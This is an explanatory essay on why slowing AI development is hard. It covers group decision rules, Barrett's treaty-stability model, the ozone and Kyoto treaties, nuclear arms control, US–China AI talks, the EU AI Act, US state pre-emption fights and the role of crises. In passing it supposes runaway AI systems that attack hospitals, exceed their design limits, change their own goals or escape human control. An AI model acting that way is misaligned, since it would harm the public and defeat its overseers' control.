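Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people acting for the common good should become less willing to act alone. They can start by sharing their evidence, which may settle the disagreement. If it doesn't, they can defer to an existing law or institution, or hold a vote and respect the result. When a vote is impossible, each can ask how a majority would probably have voted. They can still believe and argue that the majority is wrong, as long as they don't act on that belief.

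In 1974 a large group of biologists similarly agreed to stop some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed the dangers. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for continuing.

AI developers would find this harder. Competition lawyers would worry about companies voting on whether one of them may release a product, so a public body would probably have to run the vote. It is also unclear who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote limited to those able to act leaves out people who could have developed the ability but thought it a bad idea. In AI, that would exclude scientists who refused to work on frontier models because they considered them too dangerous, as well as nearly everyone the release would affect.

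A more basic objection is that people who ignored the majority have done a lot of good. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites Ignaz Semmelweis, who pressed doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. It argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, and that anyone who wants to stop a project should show what harm it would do. Bostrom and colleagues concede that lone action may have done more good than harm overall. They reply that we may remember its successes better than its failures, and that scientists now win prizes for originality rather than being punished for it. Some of the famous cases, such as Tubman's, also involve a conflict of values more than a mistaken estimate, since slaveholders were not trying to work out what was best for everyone.

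A rule against acting alone can also let one person block something good. If a beneficial release needs the consent of all ten developers, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, at least one will block it about 40% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse and give the United Nations Security Council veto as an example.

Intermediate rules do better than either extreme. If a release needed the support of at least two of the ten, a harmful one would get through about 9% of the time instead of 40%, and a beneficial one would fail only if at least nine of the ten were wrong. The number required should depend on which mistake is worse. A developer can't take back weights it wrongly publishes, but if it wrongly withholds them, it can still publish a year later, having lost a year's benefits. It makes sense to require much more agreement for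 the few models that could help someone kill a great many people.

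## Why states struggle to reach agreements that hold

A national law can bind AI developers only within that country. Slowing a technology that several countries are building therefore takes a treaty, and no world government exists to enforce one. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) analysed which treaties would last if each country stayed only while membership suited it. Economists call a treaty self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

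### Why large coalitions fall apart

Suppose identical countries each decide how much effort to put into reducing a shared danger. Each unit of effort adds 1 to every country's payoff, including that of the country making it. Making an effort of *q* also subtracts *q*²/2 from a country's own payoff, so each extra unit subtracts more than the last.

A country acting alone gains *q* from supplying effort *q*, at a cost of *q*²/2, so it does best by supplying 1. Members of a coalition choose the effort that is best for the whole coalition. In a coalition of *k* members, a unit of effort from one member is worth *k* to the group, so each member supplies *k*, the value of *q* that maximizes *kq* − *q*²/2. Each outsider still supplies 1.

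With *N* countries in total, the members supply *k*² between them and the outsiders supply *N* − *k*. After paying its own cost, a member gets:

payoff from staying = *k*² + (*N* − *k*) − *k*²/2

If it leaves, the other members each cut their effort to *k* − 1, and the leaver supplies 1 at a cost of ½:

payoff from leaving = (*k* − 1)² + (*N* − *k* + 1) − ½

Staying is at least as good as leaving only if:

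*k*² − 4*k* + 3 ≤ 0

The left side equals (*k* − 1)(*k* − 3), which is positive whenever *k* exceeds 3, so no stable coalition can have more than three members, however many countries there are. The table shows the results for ten countries.

| Members | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

If all ten countries joined, each would get a payoff of 50, compared with 9.5 if there were no agreement. But any one of them could get 81.5 by leaving, because it would still benefit from the other nine's substantial efforts. A coalition of three gives the ten countries an average payoff of 14.3, which is about 12% of the gain available from full cooperation. With 200 countries, a coalition of three achieves only 0.03% of the possible gain. This is why Barrett was pessimistic about treaties on problems that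 many countries share.

In this model, raising the stakes doesn't change the maximum size of a stable coalition. If every unit of effort were worth 10 instead of 1, the payoffs from staying and leaving would both be 100 times as large, so the limit would still be three. Persuading governments that AI is more dangerous than they thought would therefore make them try harder, but it wouldn't make a larger coalition stable.

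### What the result depends on

Real treaties have more members than this. Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* puts the average environmental agreement at 25 countries, and more than three-quarters of the agreements have more than five. This is partly because many treaties require little beyond what their members would have done anyway, so members have little reason to leave.

The limit of three also depends on the assumption that each unit of effort is always worth the same. If disaster instead strikes when total effort falls below a known threshold, as in the collective-risk games, a single departure can bring it on, which gives each country a strong reason to stay. Another assumption is that members can respond to a departure only by reducing their own effort, and not by restricting trade with the country that left or paying it to return.

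The simple case also treats membership as a single decision. When countries meet repeatedly, a country tempted to cheat has to consider how others will behave later. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) found that the number of countries able to sustain repeated cooperation depends on the problem. For some problems three countries are "too many", and for others 200 is a "small" number.

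Later economists found other ways for coalitions to grow. Marco Battaglini and Bård Harstad (2016) considered treaties that limit emissions but leave investment in clean technology to each country. If one country stays out, the rest can sign a short agreement instead of a long one. Countries invest less under a short agreement, so staying out hurts the free-rider too. Splitting the world into two blocs, each with its own treaty, doesn't seem to solve the problem. According to VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*, Barrett's result still holds with two blocs if there are many countries.

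Political short-sightedness can even lead more countries to join a treaty. *Present Bias in Politics and Self-Committing Treaties* (Harstad and Kessler, 2024) models politicians who want future governments to act responsibly but are tempted to spend while in office. Such politicians may sign a treaty to constrain their successors or themselves, so more countries join than in the standard theory. This effect is strongest when each country's actions matter little to the others, which makes it less useful for an AI disaster that would cross borders.

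### Montreal and Kyoto

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of a large treaty that worked. Its members agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and later agreed to stop making them almost entirely. Every country has ratified the protocol.

Members also agreed to stop trading CFCs with non-members, and later to stop importing products that contained them. In the ten-country example, a country that left a complete coalition would gain 31.5, so it would stay if its trade with the other nine were worth more than that. The threat grows as more countries join, because an outsider loses access to more of the world market. Rich members created a fund in 1990 to cover poorer countries' extra costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

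The low cost of replacing CFCs mattered at least as much. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it $1.4 trillion in benefits even if it acted alone, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If other countries took part, the benefits rose to $3.6 trillion. The United States therefore wasn't in a prisoner's dilemma. It is hard to say how much the trade measures added, because they wouldn't have to be used if the threat of them worked.

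The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had neither advantage. Harstad notes that 35 countries committed to cutting greenhouse gas emissions by an average of 5% from 1990 levels. Developing countries, including China, had no targets, and the protocol included no trade penalties for countries that stayed out. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30%, but it could avoid this by not taking part in that period.

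Cutting emissions also meant replacing much of the energy system, which was very expensive. William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer (2000) estimated that the Kyoto Protocol would cost the United States about $325 billion and bring benefits of $12 billion. Later research suggests that climate change does more damage than they assumed, but American politicians at the time saw the protocol as a bad deal. The United States never ratified it, and Canada, which was going to miss its target, withdrew in 2011. Igor Shishlov and colleagues (2016) found that every country that took full part complied, helped by the collapse of heavy industry in former communist countries. But global carbon dioxide emissions rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

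Supporters of AI treaties often cite the ozone treaties as a precedent. In *AI race needs a brake pedal*, an opinion article in The Korea Times, Nicolas Miailhe of the diplomacy group AI Safety Connect points out that governments began with the 1985 Vienna Convention, which set common definitions but no binding limits. Researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer weeks later, and the Montreal Protocol followed within two and a half years. He wants AI governance to develop the same way, with shared definitions first and binding rules once the evidence is undeniable.

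The evidence in 1987 was less decisive than this suggests. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the ozone hole had little influence on the talks because scientists hadn't yet established what caused it. AI also has no equivalent of the cheap substitutes for CFCs, so an agreement on it looks more like the Kyoto Protocol in that respect. Narrower systems might provide some of the benefits of frontier AI with less danger, but a government that gave up the most capable models would expect to lose a lot of money and military power.

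### The bomb

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan to control atomic energy. An international authority would own or control every dangerous activity, beginning with uranium mining, and would send inspectors to look for secret work. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was working.

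The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would have had to open their country to inspectors and stop their own bomb project while the Americans were still armed. The Soviet proposal would have made the Americans disarm before anyone could check what the Soviets were doing. A United Nations commission endorsed Baruch's plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never carried out. The Soviets tested a bomb in 1949. Only two countries really had to agree, which is within Barrett's limit of three, but neither would act first because it didn't trust the other to follow.

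Later negotiators got further by choosing limits that each side could check. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. They left out underground tests because the Americans wanted seven inspections a year to tell explosions from earthquakes and the Soviets would accept no more than three. Satellites made it possible to count missile launchers, so a 1972 treaty limited launchers and forbade interference with the satellites. In 1987 the two superpowers accepted inspectors on their territory and agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles.

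The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union joined it while running a huge secret weapons programme. Inspections would have been difficult anyway, because a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) argue that arms control is rare because an inspection thorough enough to catch a cheat may also reveal secrets that an enemy could use.

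New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, ended in February 2026, according to El Balad's *اتفاق ثلاثي بين أمريكا وروسيا والصين لخفض المخاطر النووية وزيادة إمدادات النفط* (2026), an Egyptian news report. On 19 November the leaders of the United States, Russia and China agreed to discuss nuclear risks but set no timetable for binding talks. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), from Chinese state media, calls three-way negotiations unfair because China's arsenal is much smaller. China could similarly object to limits on AI computing power on the grounds that it has less than the United States.

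### Two countries with most of the computing power

Miailhe puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. The American and Chinese figures match those that Konstantin Pilz and colleagues published in 2025, using a dataset of AI supercomputers that covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world total. Even if these shares are quite inaccurate, the American and Chinese governments have authority over most of the machines that can train frontier models.

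Having only two countries involved should make agreement easier. In Barrett's model, the treaty that is best for two countries is also self-enforcing. Each supplies 2 units of effort and gets a payoff of 2. If either leaves, the agreement ends, both supply 1 unit, and each gets 1.5. Neither can leave and free-ride on the other's effort, as a country leaving a treaty of ten can. The two governments also share an interest in avoiding an AI that nobody controls, since it could harm both regardless of who built it.

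All this assumes that each country can see what the other is doing. If one can secretly cut its effort to 1 while the other keeps supplying 2, the payoffs are as follows, with the American payoff first.

| | China supplies 2 | China supplies 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **US supplies 2** | 2, 2 | 1, 2.5 |
| **US supplies 1** | 2.5, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 |

States deciding whether to keep an agreement on AI face a prisoner's dilemma, which inspections could solve only if they exposed cheating quickly enough. In a simple case, a state that cheats gains as much each year before it is caught as it loses each year after the agreement collapses, compared with keeping its word. If the agreement would otherwise have been useful for ten years, the state comes out ahead only if it hides its cheating for more than five. If AI moves so fast that the agreement matters for only two years, the state needs to hide its cheating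 for just over one. If a short lead in AI brought a permanent advantage, the state might not care about being caught afterwards.

Rivalry makes cheating more tempting. Suppose that each country also loses 0.5 for every unit by which its restraint exceeds its rival's, and gains 0.5 when the difference goes the other way. A secret cheat would then cut its effort to 0.5, and its gain would rise from 0.5 to about 1.1. Donald Trump seems to see AI somewhat like this. Global Times, citing CBS News, quotes him as saying "Whoever wins SI wins". (His administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.)

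Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, considers enforceable agreements politically untenable for the United States and China at present. It argues that the United States has no reason to accept international limits on its companies because it can regulate them at home, and that China cannot let outsiders examine confidential model weights and training processes. The argument about the United States is weaker, because a treaty could also slow Chinese developers, which American law can't do.

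Inspectors might need to see a model's weights, depending on what a treaty limited. Governments could probably spot very large data centres from their buildings and electricity use, but they couldn't tell from a satellite whether the chips inside were training a new model or answering customers' questions. Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed that chips keep occasional snapshots of the models they train. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that each snapshot came from a permitted training run. Inspectors could check this in a facility that both sides trusted, so that the model's secrets stayed there.

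Rival states have never tried to verify an AI agreement by tracking each other's chips. This method also becomes less useful as developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer chips, since inspectors would have to track more and smaller sites. Export controls could make tracking harder still by pushing China to make its own chips. The United States knows roughly how many advanced chips American companies sell, but would find it harder to count Chinese ones. Trump acknowledged in November, according to Global Times, that China will develop its own chips if it can't buy American ones.

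### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Talks between the US and China sped up in September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the two sides at a meeting in New York on 20 September (Reuters, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). Five days later, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The US calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), while China calls it the China–US AI Dialogue.

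In official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House promised another exchange "by November 2026", while China promised one "in November 2026". A Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, later gave the date as 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, still described the exchange as due that month. There seems to be no public confirmation that it took place or was cancelled. Abiri thinks the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

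Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent expected the two sides to advance the dialogue there. The dialogue's aims included sharing good practice in testing advanced models and alerting each other directly to serious incidents. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

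The main result on AI was an understanding about its military use. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent announced that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. This extends the two countries' 2024 understanding that AI should not make decisions about nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the new understanding in any written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has defined a major operation or explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

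A state's promise to keep humans in charge of military decisions is hard to verify, because outsiders can't easily tell whether an officer weighed up a decision or just pressed a button when the computer told him to. The promise may hold anyway, because most generals don't want to hand a war over to a machine. But it would be less reliable in a crisis in which a few seconds' delay seemed dangerous.

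The incident channel has better prospects because both countries usually gain from using it. If a runaway system is attacking one country's hospitals, that country learns what is happening, and the other can make clear that it didn't order the attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He suggested unauthorised access by an AI agent to computers in either country as a likely trigger. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought in the same article that September's modest results might be close to the most the two countries could achieve, since the Americans are ahead but the Chinese are near enough to believe they can catch up.

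On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China by limiting its remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and two Chinese ministries objected. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the new curbs as a test of how long the thaw between the two countries could last. According to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Trump and Xi will next meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

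Chinese specialists also disagree with American AI executives' call to slow AI down. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that at a forum in Hong Kong, the government adviser Gao Wen opposed a slowdown and said development matters more than anything else. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese AI strategy institute, favoured safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in aviation. The speakers were open to cooperating with the United States on risks. An agreement on testing and reporting therefore looks much more attainable than one on the pace of development.

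### Summits and United Nations bodies

Agreements among many countries have so far been broad and undemanding. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul the following May, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks, but China did not join them. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. US Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit against excessive regulation. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration in New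 Delhi in February 2026.

None of these texts is binding. Barrett's theory would suggest that many states will sign an agreement that requires nothing of them, so it is surprising that governments sometimes refused. They may worry that a vague statement will become the basis for a stricter one, or they may want voters to see them refuse.

The United Nations has tried to build more permanent institutions for governing AI. In 2024 its advisory body on AI made seven proposals, listed in Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI*, including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a fund for poorer countries. None of the seven would create an inspectorate or a regulator. The General Assembly has since created the panel and the dialogue. In February 2026, 117 countries voted to appoint the panel's 40 members, and two, including the United States, voted against.

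Chatham House doubts that these bodies can do much, because the UN can't override powerful governments and it seeks consensus, which tends to produce the weakest text that everyone will accept. That is a fair objection to the UN as an enforcer, but a panel can be useful without punishing anyone. If American and Chinese scientists agreed on where a dangerous threshold lay, their governments would have a definite limit to negotiate over, and having one made a great difference to players in the laboratory games.

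### What middle powers could do

Countries without frontier developers can't slow AI down directly, but they can refuse to buy it. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and members of the European Union make access to their combined markets conditional on independent audits and safety tests before release. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a related call for an international AI agency. LaForge and Orr want the group to have a common agenda ready for the June 2027 AI summit in Geneva.

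This resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade measures, except that the pressure falls on companies. Suppose that the required tests would cost a developer $2 billion, mainly through delay, and that each participating country brings it $600 million in profit. If three countries insist on the tests, the developer will abandon their markets, because losing $1.8 billion is better than testing. If four insist, it would lose $2.4 billion by leaving, so it tests. A member of a group of four that valued the tests more than a quicker release would not gain by dropping out, because the developer would then leave the other three markets rather than test. This makes the group more stable than Barrett's simple coalition. But it is hard to start, because no country wants to be one of three that lose access to the best models and get nothing in return.

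Chatham House has found little interest in taking that chance. Middle powers worry about losing access to frontier AI, many developing countries depend on the United States or China for technology, and the European Union's AI rules have not spread abroad as it hoped. The United States might also retaliate. Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

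Even a successful group could test only the models that companies wanted to sell to it. A developer could keep its most capable model for its own research or offer it only to customers at home. Anyone could also download an open-weight model from a country outside the group, regardless of the group's rules on sales.

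## Slow lawmaking and the effect of crises

A government can control the AI developers in its own country without a treaty, but it usually needs a law, and major laws take years. Scholars explained this slowness long before anyone tried to regulate AI.

### Three sources of delay

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis uses the title term for the people and bodies whose consent a new policy needs. AI law could be rated from 0 (no rules) to 10 (very strict), with the present law at 2. Each veto player accepts a change only if it brings the law closer to what that player wants.

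| Veto player | Preferred strictness | Changes it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| House | 7 | Anything above 2 |
| Senate | 5 | Between 2 and 8 |
| President | 3 | Between 2 and 4 |

All three would accept any law between 2 and 4. If the president preferred 1, though, he would accept only looser rules, which the House and Senate would reject, so the law would stay at 2. If a fourth veto player who preferred 4 joined the three in the table, nothing would change, because it would accept every law the president accepts. The distance between veto players' preferences can therefore matter more than the number of players. In a 1999 study of laws on working conditions in Western Europe, Tsebelis found that governments whose parties disagreed more passed fewer important laws in this area.

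The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI developers $1 billion in total and bring 300 million people benefits worth $3 billion in total. Each developer would lose an average of $200 million, which easily justifies hiring lobbyists. Each member of the public would gain an average of $10, which is hardly enough to justify spending an hour reading the bill, and would get it whether or not they campaigned.

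*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), reports that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by over 50% in four years, to $175 million in 2025. Lobbying doesn't reliably get results, however. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) followed 98 American policy disputes and found that the richer side had little advantage, but that most disputes ended with no change in policy. Companies that want to keep policy as it is have the easier job, since they may need to persuade only one person or institution with the power to block a change.

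David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology's course while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission in the early 1900s that thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. The commission could hardly have foreseen suburbs where daily life depends on driving.

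This dilemma fits some kinds of AI better than others. If a model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can change or withdraw it overnight, though customers who have built their businesses around it may object. The developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

### How much AI changes while a law is in progress

A major law often takes three years. If the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles every four months, it doubles nine times in that period, a 512-fold increase. If it doubles every seven months, METR's average for 2019 to 2025, the increase is about 35-fold. So if AI systems could handle one-hour tasks when officials started drafting, at the slower rate they could handle tasks of about a working week by the end, and at the faster rate tasks of about three months of full-time work.

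These factors measure change in the regulated technology rather than harm, which could stay low if longer tasks turn out to be mostly useful, or jump if systems acquire one dangerous skill. Some rules also stay useful longer than others. A duty to report serious accidents makes sense whatever AI can do, whereas a list of dangerous systems may be out of date before it takes effect.

### The European Union's AI Act

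The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious AI law so far. The table includes the dates that the EU changed in 2026.

| Date | Step | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law | 0 |
| December 2023 | Parliament and governments agree on a text | 32 |
| August 2024 | The law enters into force | 39 |
| February 2025 | Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, apply | 45 |
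| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models apply | 51 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can start fining those developers | 63 |
| December 2027 | Duties apply to "high-risk" uses such as hiring (originally August 2026) | 79 |
| August 2028 | Duties apply to high-risk AI inside regulated products (originally August 2027) | 87 |

The 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models. The slow process did some good, because legislators were still working on the law when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and could add such rules. If they had finished in a year, the law would have left out the models that now worry people most.

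Wilkinson and colleagues note that France and Germany, citing competitiveness, weakened the rules for these models. Italy joined them in late 2023. Blocking a law takes at least four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population. The three countries have about 47%, so they needed only one more government to block the law.

The Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply weren't ready. The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) reports that the postponement took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of those duties would have applied. Company experts sit on the committees that write the standards, so industry bears some responsibility for their delay. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute Europe's wider retreat to industry pressure, fear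 of American retaliation and worry about growth.

The postponement took eight months, compared with 39 for the original law, partly because its text was much simpler. Tsebelis's theory also helps to explain the difference. The same institutions had to consent both times, but they act quickly when they want the same thing.

### States against Washington

American states have acted faster than Congress, which has passed no comprehensive AI law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an industry count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill by the same legislator, Scott Wiener, a year earlier. New York has passed a similar law, and Connecticut's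 governor signed a broad one in 2026 although CCIA had asked him to veto it.

The main dispute is now over whether federal law should override state law on the same subject, which is called pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Trump administration then tried other routes, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order in December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's wherever the two conflict.

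An executive order can't repeal a state law, but federal pressure may still have helped to weaken a law in Colorado and stop a bill in Utah. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. In May 2026, after the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had sued but before any court ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law based on notices to consumers. In Utah, a Republican state representative, Doug Fiefia, proposed that large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. His bill cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then told the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later unseated a state senator and plans to try again.

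In Congress, the two parties' leading sponsors of AI legislation have moved apart on how far federal law should override state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and let stricter ones stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not accepted the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

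### Reasons for waiting and for lighter rules

Conflicting state laws are a problem for companies that operate nationwide. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group that opposed Connecticut's law, complained at a debate that some laws require websites to check users' ages while others restrict the information needed to do so. He also warned that conflicting rules burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His group estimates that federal pre-emption would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, based on the group's own assumptions, and the estimate leaves out any harm that state laws might prevent.

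A better argument for waiting, drawn from the theory of veto players, is that those who can block a new law can also block its repeal. Legislators who write rules before they understand the technology may therefore be stuck with bad ones for decades. Opponents of regulation add that China will not wait, and that general laws on fraud, negligence and product safety already cover much of the harm AI could do.

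However, the argument about bad laws also applies to pre-emption. A federal law that blocked state rules and set weak standards would be just as hard to repeal, and would leave states unable to respond if AI turned out more dangerous than Congress expected. Fiefia said in the same debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI." He sees states as places to test different rules, though he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

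Trahan's approach addresses part of his objection, but it may not give companies the single rulebook they want. A state's five-day deadline for incident reports is easy to compare with a federal deadline of 15 days. It is harder to compare a law that requires outside audits with one that gives whistleblowers stronger protection, and companies would probably end up arguing in court about which is more protective.

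### Money and votes in November 2026

By Olson's reasoning, AI companies should have had a large advantage over the public in the midterm elections. They spent heavily, often through super PACs, which are political funds that may spend without limit if they don't coordinate with candidates. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) put combined spending by the cryptocurrency and AI industries at $250 million. Most of the races they entered were for safe seats, but nearly three-quarters of the money went to competitive races. By the next morning, 12 of the competitive races had been called, and the industries' side had lost nine of them.

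Democrats won almost everywhere that year, and much of the technology industry's money had gone to Republicans, so these losses don't show that the money was useless or that it backfired.

The AI industry was also divided, which Olson's simple case doesn't allow for. Leading the Future, a group backed by the investor Marc Andreessen, wanted light federal rules and spent at least $54 million. Public First (unrelated to the polling company of that name) wanted stricter rules and spent over $63 million, some of it from Anthropic and Dario Amodei. About 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with ten of Public First's 17, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. But Leading the Future had backed many candidates who were going to win anyway, so the totals are weak evidence of either group's influence.

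Its best-known success was a Democratic primary in New York, where it spent $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law. Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's original law, both won seats in the House. The political scientist James Q. Wilson observed that when the public is not organised, ambitious politicians can make up for it by building careers on the public's behalf, as these three legislators tried to do.

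AI clearly mattered to voters. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, and two-thirds expected AI to do more harm than good. It is less clear what voters wanted done. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) emphasises opposition to data centres, but a vote against a data centre because of electricity bills doesn't show support for testing whether AI systems can escape human control. Voters who reward visible relief over preparedness may do the same with AI.

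The Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but they will still need Republican support to regulate AI.

| What a Democratic AI bill needs | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| A simple majority | No Republicans | No Republicans |
| 60 votes to end debate in the Senate | | 4 Republicans |
| Two-thirds to override President Trump's veto | 31 Republicans | 11 Republicans |

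Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take subjects away from their own committees.

### Crises that change policy

Many people who expect ordinary politics to fail hope that a warning shot will bring action. The political scientist Thomas Birkland developed the theory of focusing events in the 1990s to explain how disasters change policy. A focusing event is sudden, fairly rare, harmful, and known to the public and officials at about the same time. It draws attention to a problem, and groups that were losing an argument can use it to recruit supporters, but it doesn't supply a policy. John Kingdon, another political scientist, argued in 1984 that a brief "window" for change opens when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political mood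 coincide.

Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for well over a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in March 1989. Seventeen months later the Oil Pollution Act became law, after both houses passed the final version unanimously. But a disaster is not always enough to get a law passed. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, the Senate rejected wider background checks for gun buyers, and Congress passed no major gun law until 2022. Both sides of that dispute were already organised, and the killings did not change what opponents of wider checks wanted.

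Wilkinson and colleagues apply this thinking to AI. They consider binding global rules nearly impossible now, partly because companies control most of the information about their systems, and argue that rapid progress may come only when a crisis makes inaction too damaging. They think governments should prepare to use the brief opening a crisis could create, though they don't want one to happen.

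The paper compares the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry computer attack of 2017 and COVID-19. The financial crisis hit every major economy at once, people broadly understood how it spread, and central banks and finance ministries had the authority to respond. It led to stricter capital rules for banks and a new international board to watch for financial risks. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and disrupted British hospitals, although Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier. Britain reformed how it handles such attacks, but little changed internationally because no international body had jurisdiction or a plan.

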